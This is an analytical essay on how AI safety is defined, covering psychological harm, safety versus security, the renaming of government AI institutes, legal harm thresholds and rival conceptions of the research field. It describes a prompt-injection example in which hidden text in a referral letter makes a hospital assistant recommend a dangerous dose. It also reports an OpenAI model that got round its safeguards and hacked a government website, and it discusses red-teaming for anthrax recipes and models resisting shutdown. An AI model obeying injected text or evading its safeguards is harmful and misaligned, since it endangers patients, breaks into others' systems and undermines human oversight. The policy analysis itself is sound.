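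Some of the worst cases do not involve concept creep. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal man and he kills himself, the way the harm came about is new, but safety engineers have always counted deaths. Severe trauma also met the old threshold. The concept widens to include milder harms only when people also count loneliness, low mood or a habit that is hard to break. Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this when they propose that developers test language models for their effect on users' "emotional wellbeing".

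The same conversation can also be trivial for one user and dangerous for another. Fearnley and Habli think that concern for vulnerable people explains much of the vertical spread. But they point out that engineers already deal with this problem, because toy standards take account of children. A small plastic wheel that is harmless to an adult can choke a toddler. By the same reasoning, a developer could treat a chatbot's effect on a severely depressed teenager as a safety matter without treating every user's bad mood as one.

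Fearnley and Habli also use the EU AI Act as an example. The Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and they quote a version of the ban from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which mentions "physical or psychological harm". The Act as adopted requires "significant harm", so although it protects against psychological harm, it is poor evidence that the law has moved towards milder cases.

Unlike Fearnley and Habli, who avoid taking a side, Fearnley and colleagues would include psychological harm in safety assessments and leave out systemic harm. They think including systemic harm would create intractable practical problems for current safety methods. They cite social media as a precedent for including psychological harm, because evidence of psychological risk there led to new rules to protect users.

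This is a sensible boundary for a company that has to write a safety case, because the company can follow a group of users for six months and measure whether they become more depressed than similar people who don't use the chatbot. It has no comparable way to find out whether the chatbot is weakening democracy. The company would still need to know how much distress counts as harm, and Fearnley and Habli note, citing a 2025 paper by Osman, that current laws and regulations do not define psychological harm.

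## How did public safety and national security enter AI safety?

While some researchers were extending AI safety to loneliness and low mood, governments were shifting its focus towards weapons, hacking and crime. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. People disagree about what these changes meant, partly because "security" can mean protecting a computer system from attackers or protecting a state's interests.

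### Safety, security and national security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns intentional attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system protects confidential information, prevents tampering and keeps working during an attack.

The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might change a few characters, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the result differs. But an attacker called Eve could change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice has to use a secret key that only she and Bob know. Engineers therefore need to know whether they are protecting the message from noise or from an attacker.

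Some cases fit both definitions. Suppose a drug salesman hides a line of white text in a referral letter, instructing any AI system that reads it to recommend his company's drug. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hospital's assistant reads the letter with the rest of the patient's record, follows the hidden instruction and recommends a standard dose to a patient whose kidneys are failing. This is a security failure because the salesman attacked the assistant on purpose. It is also a safety failure because he only wanted to sell more of the drug and did not intend to harm the patient.

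*AI Safety vs. AI Security* accepts that safety and security overlap. In its example, a hacker takes over a driverless car (a security breach) and the car crashes (a safety failure). But if the hacker wanted the car to crash, the harm was intended, and by the paper's definition the crash shouldn't count as a safety failure. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions matter. If only those of developers and users count, nearly every attack that hurts someone is also a safety failure. If the attacker's count too, whether the crash is a safety failure depends on what the hacker intended, which no car designer can know.

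Asking what would have prevented the harm is more useful. The hospital could strip hidden text from letters, which would stop the salesman but not an honest mistake. Or it could check every dose against the patient's latest kidney test, which would catch both. The two goals can also conflict. A system easier to understand is easier to debug but also easier to attack, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

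National security differs from other kinds of security because it concerns the protection of a state. If a foreign spy copies an American company's model, the theft is a security breach for the company and a national security concern for the American government, even though the model works as before and nobody is hurt. If a thief tricks the hospital's assistant into revealing one patient's record, that is also a security breach, but not a national security concern. A government may even regard falling behind a rival as a threat to national security when every AI system in the country is safe and secure.

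Many languages use one everyday word for safety and security, including German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Italian (*sicurezza*) and Chinese (*anquan*). French has two, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but in the nuclear industry *sûreté* means protection from accidents, while in aviation it means protection from attackers. France founded an AI institute with *sécurité* in its name two weeks before Britain renamed its own. English accounts translate the word in the French institute's name as "security", though "safety" would be equally good.

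Institutes named for "safety" and those named for "security", both *seguridad* in Spanish, still work together. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to share research and information on what the most advanced systems can do.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered national security and public safety in a single definition. It applied the term "dual-use foundation model" to a large general-purpose model that was good at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or could easily be modified to be.

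The order gave three examples: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception. The first two involve someone who means to do harm, but a model could deceive its operators without anyone intending it. "National economic security", meanwhile, is an interest of the state.

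Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the military, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They had to share the results of their safety tests with the government (CGTN, 2026). A separate part of the order dealt with discrimination by AI. A model trained with far fewer calculations than the reporting threshold could still break civil rights law by giving Black patients worse advice.

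The American and British safety institutes opened within days of the order. The American institute was to develop standards for safety, security and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and help researchers study emerging risks and known impacts. The British government promised that its institute would explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Bias was therefore part of its remit from the start, even if it was never the main reason for founding the institute.

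### What the institutes added and dropped

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. The team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the most advanced models.

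The same announcement said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth may be right about how his staff spent their time, but in 2023 the government had promised more than security work. The announcement doesn't define freedom of speech, which could have meant limits on what chatbots say or the freedom of the people who use them.

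Kyle (2025) gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. The institute would test models wherever they came from. It would also study whether danger could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The letter shows that the institute still covered the risk most closely associated with its old name, although Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* had reported that it was dropping "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

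The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test what their models could do, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples.

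Several of the new tasks had more to do with American power than with harm from AI. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track international competition and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It was also to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. CAISI could therefore oppose a British safety law that American companies disliked, even if it protected many people.

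The list does not mention bias, the authentication of AI-generated content or models that escape human control. Lutnick mentioned speech only when he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He treated speech as something that earlier policy had threatened, whereas Britain set it aside as a subject for its institute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

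That December, the international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its members' work.

### How laws define the harm

American state legislators have tried to define the worst harms with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

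The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the figure at $500 million and referred to "mass casualties" without specifying a number. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. A discussion draft of a federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office also uses the term "catastrophic risks".

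The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains no such figures. Providers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, in which a model changes many people's beliefs or behaviour. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so these providers also agree to look for further risks, which could include discrimination. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

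Some AI companies have set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then identifies capabilities that could lead to such harm. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

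| Text | People killed or badly hurt | Money | Type of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | No figure | No figure | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a poorly supervised model, comparable harms |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evasion of control |
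| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, crimes by an unsupervised model |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |

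The types of event covered matter more than the numerical thresholds. Suppose an update to the hospital's model makes it recommend the wrong dose of a common heart drug, and 60 patients across the country die before anyone notices. That exceeds California's threshold of 50 deaths. But the model didn't help anyone with a weapon or escape human control, and because doctors approved every dose, it didn't commit a crime unsupervised. The deaths would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. Medical device rules and liability law would still apply, which is a reasonable argument for leaving such accidents out. Still, a reader who took the term "catastrophic risk" literally would expect 60 deaths to count.

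SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents well below the catastrophic threshold. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report this to the state. But if an AI agent broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

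The companies' capability thresholds have a practical advantage over figures for deaths, because a developer can test for them before anything has gone wrong. It can give novices a laboratory problem with and without the model's help and compare the results, but it cannot measure in advance whether 40 or 60 people would die. The number of deaths also depends on how many people would use the capability and how well the police, hospitals and other defences would cope, which the test doesn't measure.

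### From review to accord in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed a new one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It allows the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency must also set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, with voluntary help from industry.

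PPC Land (2026) argues that Trump's review follows the same logic as Biden's reporting requirement, since both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did. The policies are similar in that respect, but Biden's was compulsory and Trump's is voluntary. An earlier draft of Trump's policy allowed 90 days for the review, and he put off signing it after investors and others in the industry objected.

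The review was also confidential. In September a coalition organised by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework that federal reviewers were using. Secrecy is easier to defend for a test that reveals how to make a pathogen than for the rules about who gets tested and when. By comparison, both carmakers and buyers know which crash tests a car has to pass.

By then, AI agents had started to make accidents and attacks harder to tell apart. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI had not intended this, so the same event was a safety failure for OpenAI and a break-in for the Australian government. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists hackers, criminals,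 states and malicious insiders as adversaries, but not the AI system itself.

The White House accord of 29 September deals with this kind of event directly. Six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) promised to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor are to check the controls, and a board committee is to oversee both. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though its text allows that laws might make sense later.

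Another order from late September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term keeps the old statutory definition for now, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That definition, from 2020, seems to cover a bank's regression formula, so a formula for calculating credit scores could officially count as super intelligence. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical technology, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Following the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October.

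Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, runs it, and it has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a security matter.

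The Justice Department's task force, announced in November, is meant both to preserve public safety and to safeguard American leadership in AI "against compromise", according to the founding memorandum quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecuting a fraudster who clones voices could serve the first aim, and prosecuting a spy who steals a model could serve the second. The memorandum does not specify which aim takes priority if staff are short.

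On 2 December, American security agencies said that AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not name the affected systems. The next day, the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

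Britain is making some of the same changes by law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers will amend a cybersecurity bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, partly through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The amendment would bring loss of control, the central worry of the people who first wrote about AI safety, into British cybersecurity law.

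### Testable threats and state capacity

Supporters of the turn to security can cite the results of testing at the British institute. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how staff there used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. They found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they tested, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. Such tests have clear results, unlike attempts to measure harm to democracy.

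Testability is a poor reason to drop bias from AI safety, because it is easier to compare the doses the assistant recommends for two otherwise identical patients than to find out whether an anthrax recipe works.

The institute also has about 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, along with £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. Few ministers would have given this much to a body that studied how politely chatbots respond. But the new name doesn't fully explain the funding, because the institute's predecessor already had £100 million in 2023, when ministers were talking about safety. The American centre was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, despite its focus on national security.

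Treating model testing as a national security matter can also make it harder to do. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said in September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Britain announced in October that it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping out one of the most experienced testing teams makes more sense as a way to control who knows what American models can do than as a way to find dangerous flaws before release.

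### Whose security?

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, saw the British renaming as a turn towards using AI in defence and national security. Its evidence was the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. That evidence is thin, because a government can study a weapon's dangers without planning to buy it, and Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what the models can do.

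The criticism fits the American case better. A centre that has to resist foreign regulation on behalf of its country's companies cannot also be a neutral judge of whether their products need regulating. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's chief describing its aim as "decisive military superiority across every domain". A weapon that served that aim perfectly would do a great deal of intended harm, so its contribution to national security would not make it safe for everyone.

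Moving everyday harms to other offices takes them away from the people who can examine models before release. Kyle did not abandon work on bias, and there is a good case for giving different problems to different bodies. But the British institute has that early access, and a programme that supports research on fairness does not. If a new model gave worse medical advice to Black patients, the people best placed to notice before its release would have been told that bias was not their focus. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* calls the Super Intelligence Force's work on threats a fine starting place for Washington, but raises a similar concern about workers' jobs.

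Some observers think less changed than the names suggest. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed CAISI as a continuation of the old institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because it held innovators to national security standards while promising not to limit them by such standards. The official texts support parts of both readings.

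| Subject | US order's threshold, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | US centre, 2025 | US accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological threats | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| AI acting outside human control | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Bias | Not named | Excluded | Not named | Not named |
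| Competition between states | Not named | Not named | Named | Not named |

Weapons and hacking appear in every column, so MacKenzie is right that the core of the remit survived. The rest changed more than it expanded. Britain added crime and dropped bias. The American centre added competition with other states and left out loss of control. The accord restored loss of control only after AI agents had broken into real organisations, and only as a promise that models will not hack anyone by accident. That promise is much narrower than the fear that people might lose control of AI altogether.

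## Which research belongs to AI safety?

No single body has the authority to define AI safety as a research field, although a government can change its own safety institute's remit with a press release. Journals, funders and hiring committees decide case by case what counts as AI safety, and they seldom state a rule. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine three possible rules and argue for the broadest, the Safety Conception.

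### Three conceptions

Under the **Safety Conception**, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Neither the size of the harm nor the research method matters. Harms from development can occur before anyone uses the system, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data.

On the **Catastrophic Conception**, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future AI systems. As evidence that people hold this view, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that people in the field generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. They also cite researchers who write "AGI safety" where others write "AI safety", but this evidence is weaker. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces "AGI safety" with the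 fear that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read him as describing the whole field, but he could just as well mean one part of it.

According to the **Engineering Conception**, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On this view, safety engineering has distinctive methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is, and research counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. Membership is therefore a matter of degree. Research that shares only the aim of safety engineering does not count, which distinguishes this view from the Safety Conception.

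Perhaps few people hold the Engineering Conception in this strict form. Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues as suggesting it, and Fearnley and Habli read that paper in much the same way. Many other authors only want AI researchers to learn from safety engineers.

### How to choose a concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method that asks how people ought to use a word. The philosopher Herman Cappelen describes it as "assessing and improving our representational devices", meaning the concepts people think with. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto.

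A new concept may be better because it explains more. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend beyond the brain. They imagined a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They proposed counting the notebook's contents among his beliefs, because they explain his actions just as other people's memories explain theirs.

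A new concept may also be better because using it does some practical good. The philosopher Sally Haslanger calls the search for such concepts ameliorative inquiry, and feminist philosophers have used this approach to rethink categories such as gender.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety to serve an explanatory purpose and a practical one. To serve the first, it should explain why the central examples of AI safety research belong to the same field. It may classify some research in surprising ways, but if it strays too far from ordinary usage, it is no longer a concept of AI safety. To serve the second, it should help to reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They claim that a definition indirectly affects how much harm occurs, through its influence on research and policy.

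### The argument for the Safety Conception

The argument from purpose A has five steps.

1. Accepted AI safety research is very varied. It includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, and software that detects unusual inputs.
2. The aim of preventing harm from AI explains what these projects have in common.
3. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out many accepted projects. Most technical research uses today's models, and its methods have no special connection to catastrophe.
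4. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosophical work on power-seeking, because engineering methods are not the best way to approach it.
5. Any other narrower rule would also separate projects that belong together, and any wider rule would let in projects with no common aim.

The third step is partly about causes. A language model can both write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained similar material. A researcher who studied only the bomb instructions would miss this shared cause. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, such as the gradual weakening of democratic elections.

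But the Catastrophic Conception excludes less research than this step implies. It includes researchers who test today's models to prevent a future catastrophe, and excludes only those with other aims. Whether the excluded work is a central example of AI safety is the point in dispute. However, the Catastrophic Conception is a poor description of what researchers publish. A literature review described in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* found that only a very small fraction of AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

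The fifth step is hasty because it generalises from two rival rules to every possible rule. Suppose research counted as AI safety only if it aimed to prevent *serious* harm from AI. That rule would include the work on power-seeking, the detection software and most research on discrimination, but exclude a study of why chatbots tell tactless jokes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that any line between serious and minor harm is arbitrary. But safety engineers routinely have to draw such a line, and Habli includes one in his definition by referring to "unacceptable" risk.

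For purpose B, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities.

1. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects only by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult experts according to what they know about reducing it.
2. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only the reduction of future catastrophes counts. In the Engineering Scenario, only projects that use engineering methods count.
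3. Both restrictions push down some projects, and shut out some experts, that could have reduced harm.
4. Communities with these restrictions will therefore probably reduce harm less than the community in the Safe Scenario.
5. The same is true of any other way to set priorities.

They add that companies could use a narrow definition as cover, talking about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would affect their current products.

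The first step assumes most of what has to be shown. A community that ranks projects by expected harm reduction will almost by definition reduce more harm than one that ranks them differently, provided its estimates are good. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects are in the field, not how to rank them. A community could adopt it and still fund whatever its senior members found interesting.

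The comparison also assumes that only the AI safety community works on harm from AI. A cancer charity can ignore heart disease without doing damage, as long as other charities fund work on it. Likewise, specialists in catastrophe and specialists in discrimination might achieve as much in two fields as in one, and know their own subjects better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reasonably reply that politicians who want advice on AI tend to consult "AI safety" experts and may not notice which other experts they have left out, but they give no data on how often this happens.

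Their practical recommendations are easier to accept than their full argument, and even a supporter of two separate fields could agree to most of them. They want conferences to publish work on social and catastrophic harms side by side, AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and people who study deception by AI to learn from research on misinformation.

### Six projects

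The differences between the conceptions are easier to see with particular projects. Adversarial robustness researchers try to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between input and output. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A compute-licensing proposal would require developers to get a licence before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

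| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | In, if the aim is to prevent harm | In, if the aim is to prevent a future catastrophe | In |
| Bias in hiring software | In | Out | In, if it uses methods such as hazard analysis |
| Theory of instrumental convergence | In | In | Out |
| Compute-licensing proposal | In | In, if the danger is catastrophic | Out |
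| Protection of artists' training data | In, if using work without consent is a harm | Out | Mostly out |
| Interpretability | In, if the aim is to prevent harm | In, if the aim is to prevent a future catastrophe | In, where it helps to find or reduce hazards |

Only the Safety Conception can include all six, which counts in its favour if all six seem to belong. But whether it includes them depends on why the work is done. For example, an engineer who makes an advertising model more robust only to save her employer money is not doing AI safety research, even if a hospital could use her technique the next day.

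### What the researchers in Singapore included

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It covers technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", deals mainly with general-purpose systems and leaves out policy research.

Robustness and interpretability each have their own sections. The theory of instrumental convergence also belongs, because the agenda includes theoretical work on why a system with goals might resist being shut down or changed.

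The agenda would cover only part of the licensing proposal. It excludes the licences themselves, which are a matter of policy, but includes research on ways to track AI hardware and on chips that enforce licences by blocking unauthorised jobs.

A program that only sorts job applications is also outside the agenda's scope because it is not general-purpose. If an employer used a general-purpose chatbot for the same task, the agenda's field tests on labour and inequality could cover it, even though the applicant would notice no difference.

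The agenda does not mention artists' rights over training data. It does include methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, as a way to find out where harmful behaviour comes from. These methods might also help an artist show that a model had learned from her paintings.

This scope doesn't match any of the three conceptions. It is narrower than the Safety Conception, but its field tests on mental health, education and political polarisation go well beyond catastrophe. The Engineering Conception comes closest, because the section on development follows what the agenda calls "a classic safety engineering framework" of specifying what the system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. But the agenda also includes theoretical work on how idealised agents would reason about morality, which few safety engineers would consider part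 of their field.

The exclusion of policy is not entirely consistent either, since the agenda calls for research on how institutions and norms can adapt to AI agents. None of this counts heavily against Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because the contributors were setting the scope of one document and they say that technical solutions are not sufficient to make AI safe.

### Aims and results

The Safety Conception classifies projects by their aims, so it includes research that achieves nothing or even makes matters worse. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) argues that safety measures in general could make matters worse if AI systems will eventually fail and more powerful systems will do more damage when they fail. Measures that postpone the failure would give people time to build more powerful systems, which would make the eventual failure more damaging. Safety research would then increase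 harm, but it would still belong to AI safety under this conception because it aims to reduce harm.

The rule also excludes research that improves safety by accident. If a games company found a way to stop characters lying to players, and the same method also stopped hospital chatbots from inventing test results, the original research would not count as AI safety research.

The best reply is that whether research belongs to a field doesn't depend on how good its results are. Medical research includes trials of drugs that turned out to harm patients. Wilhelm Röntgen was doing physics when he discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors could use them even though his work belonged to another field. In the same way, AI safety researchers can use the games company's discovery without classifying it as AI safety research.

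This reply works well for defining a discipline, but it is a poor guide to allocating funding. A funder who wants to reduce harm should care about what a project is likely to achieve, whatever its researchers intend. Because the Safe Scenario is based on expected results and the Safety Conception is based on aims, Harding and Kirk-Giannini need one rule for deciding which research belongs to AI safety and another for deciding which research to prioritize.

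A second problem is that their complaint about gatekeeping under the Catastrophic Conception also applies to the Safety Conception. Two robustness papers with identical experiments could be classified differently because only one mentions harm. They can fairly reply that their requirement is much easier to meet. To satisfy the Catastrophic Conception, an author has to argue that today's results will carry over to future systems, whereas nearly anyone can add a sentence about preventing harm. But if one sentence is enough, a lot of research that has little to do with safety will qualify.

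Judging a project's aim by its design rather than its author's motives would help. A study that measures how many dangerous doses get past a hospital's filter is about preventing harm, even if its author only wants a promotion. This approach helps less with interpretability research, where the same measurements can be used for both safety and profit.

### Harmed compared with what?

Saying that something harmed a person usually means that it left her worse off than some alternative would have, and people can disagree about which alternative to compare against. Suppose a patient follows the hospital assistant's advice and is ill for nine days.

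| Compared with | Days ill | Did the assistant harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 14 | No, she recovered five days sooner |
| Her doctor without the assistant | 7 | Yes, by two days |
| The treatment that medical guidelines require | 5 | Yes, by four days |

The second row uses a counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. This is the most popular choice, but it can fail to count biased decisions as harms. Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, and the manager it replaced would have rejected her for the same reason. She is no worse off than she would have been without the program, so on this baseline the program did not harm her. The rejection counts as a harm only if we compare it with the fair treatment she was entitled to, as the third row does with medical care.

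Whether artists are harmed also depends on the baseline. If a company trains a model on an illustrator's drawings without asking her, and she sells as many drawings as before, she has lost no income. The company may still have wronged her, because she had a right to be asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such cases as harms but do not say which baseline they use.

A theory of harm also has to establish whose interests count. *Safe AI and moral AI* describes a safe AI system as one that does not unduly harm or endanger humans "and, perhaps, other sentient beings". If other sentient beings do count, an AI system that helps a farmer fit more hens into a shed could be unsafe. The Safety Conception refers to harms from AI without specifying who is harmed. Read literally, it would also cover research on whether training could hurt an AI system, if such systems ever became able to suffer.

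Fearnley and colleagues instead propose limiting the kinds of harm that count. They define *safe* AI in terms of physical and psychological harm, while *ethical* AI also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. They point out that physical harm is comparatively easy to observe and measure, and that hardly anyone defends it. Their scheme would move hiring bias and artists' rights to ethics, but keep biased medical advice in safety, since the wrong dose injures the patient whatever caused the error. Someone who studied bias in both hospitals and recruitment would therefore work in two fields, probably using the same statistical methods.

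One defence of the Safety Conception is that a field doesn't need a complete theory of its central concept. Doctors have never agreed on a definition of health, but they know that a fatal overdose is bad for the patient. Most AI safety research deals with outcomes that are harmful on any sensible baseline, and in the remaining cases researchers can state which baseline they are using.

This is a good reply, but it may mean that the people best able to say whether a fairness score measures anything worth measuring don't count as AI safety researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that AI safety researchers take it for granted that certain outcomes are harmful and can be measured, and that work challenging these assumptions often falls outside the field.

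### Harm from AI systems

If a definition of AI safety includes the phrase "from AI systems", any doubt about what counts as an AI system is also a doubt about which research belongs to the field. For example, if a bank's regression formula is not AI, a project to make it fairer is not AI safety research. But if the bank replaced the formula with a neural network, the same researchers' work could count as AI safety research, even if their method didn't change.

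It can also be unclear whether harm comes "from" AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a technology can cause harm even when it behaves as intended and no single person misuses it, as fossil fuels do by changing the climate. The Safety Conception can include such harm, since it requires neither an accident nor misuse. But it then includes many indirect effects. For example, if AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, a vaccine against that virus reduces harm from AI. The Singapore agenda does call for research on strengthening biological defences against misuse of AI.

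Requiring research to have a particular aim keeps AI safety to a reasonable size, because the field then does not include all vaccine research. Developing a vaccine counts if scientists do it because of AI, but not if they do it only to prevent ordinary flu. As a result, two laboratories might be doing identical work with only one of them counted as doing AI safety research.

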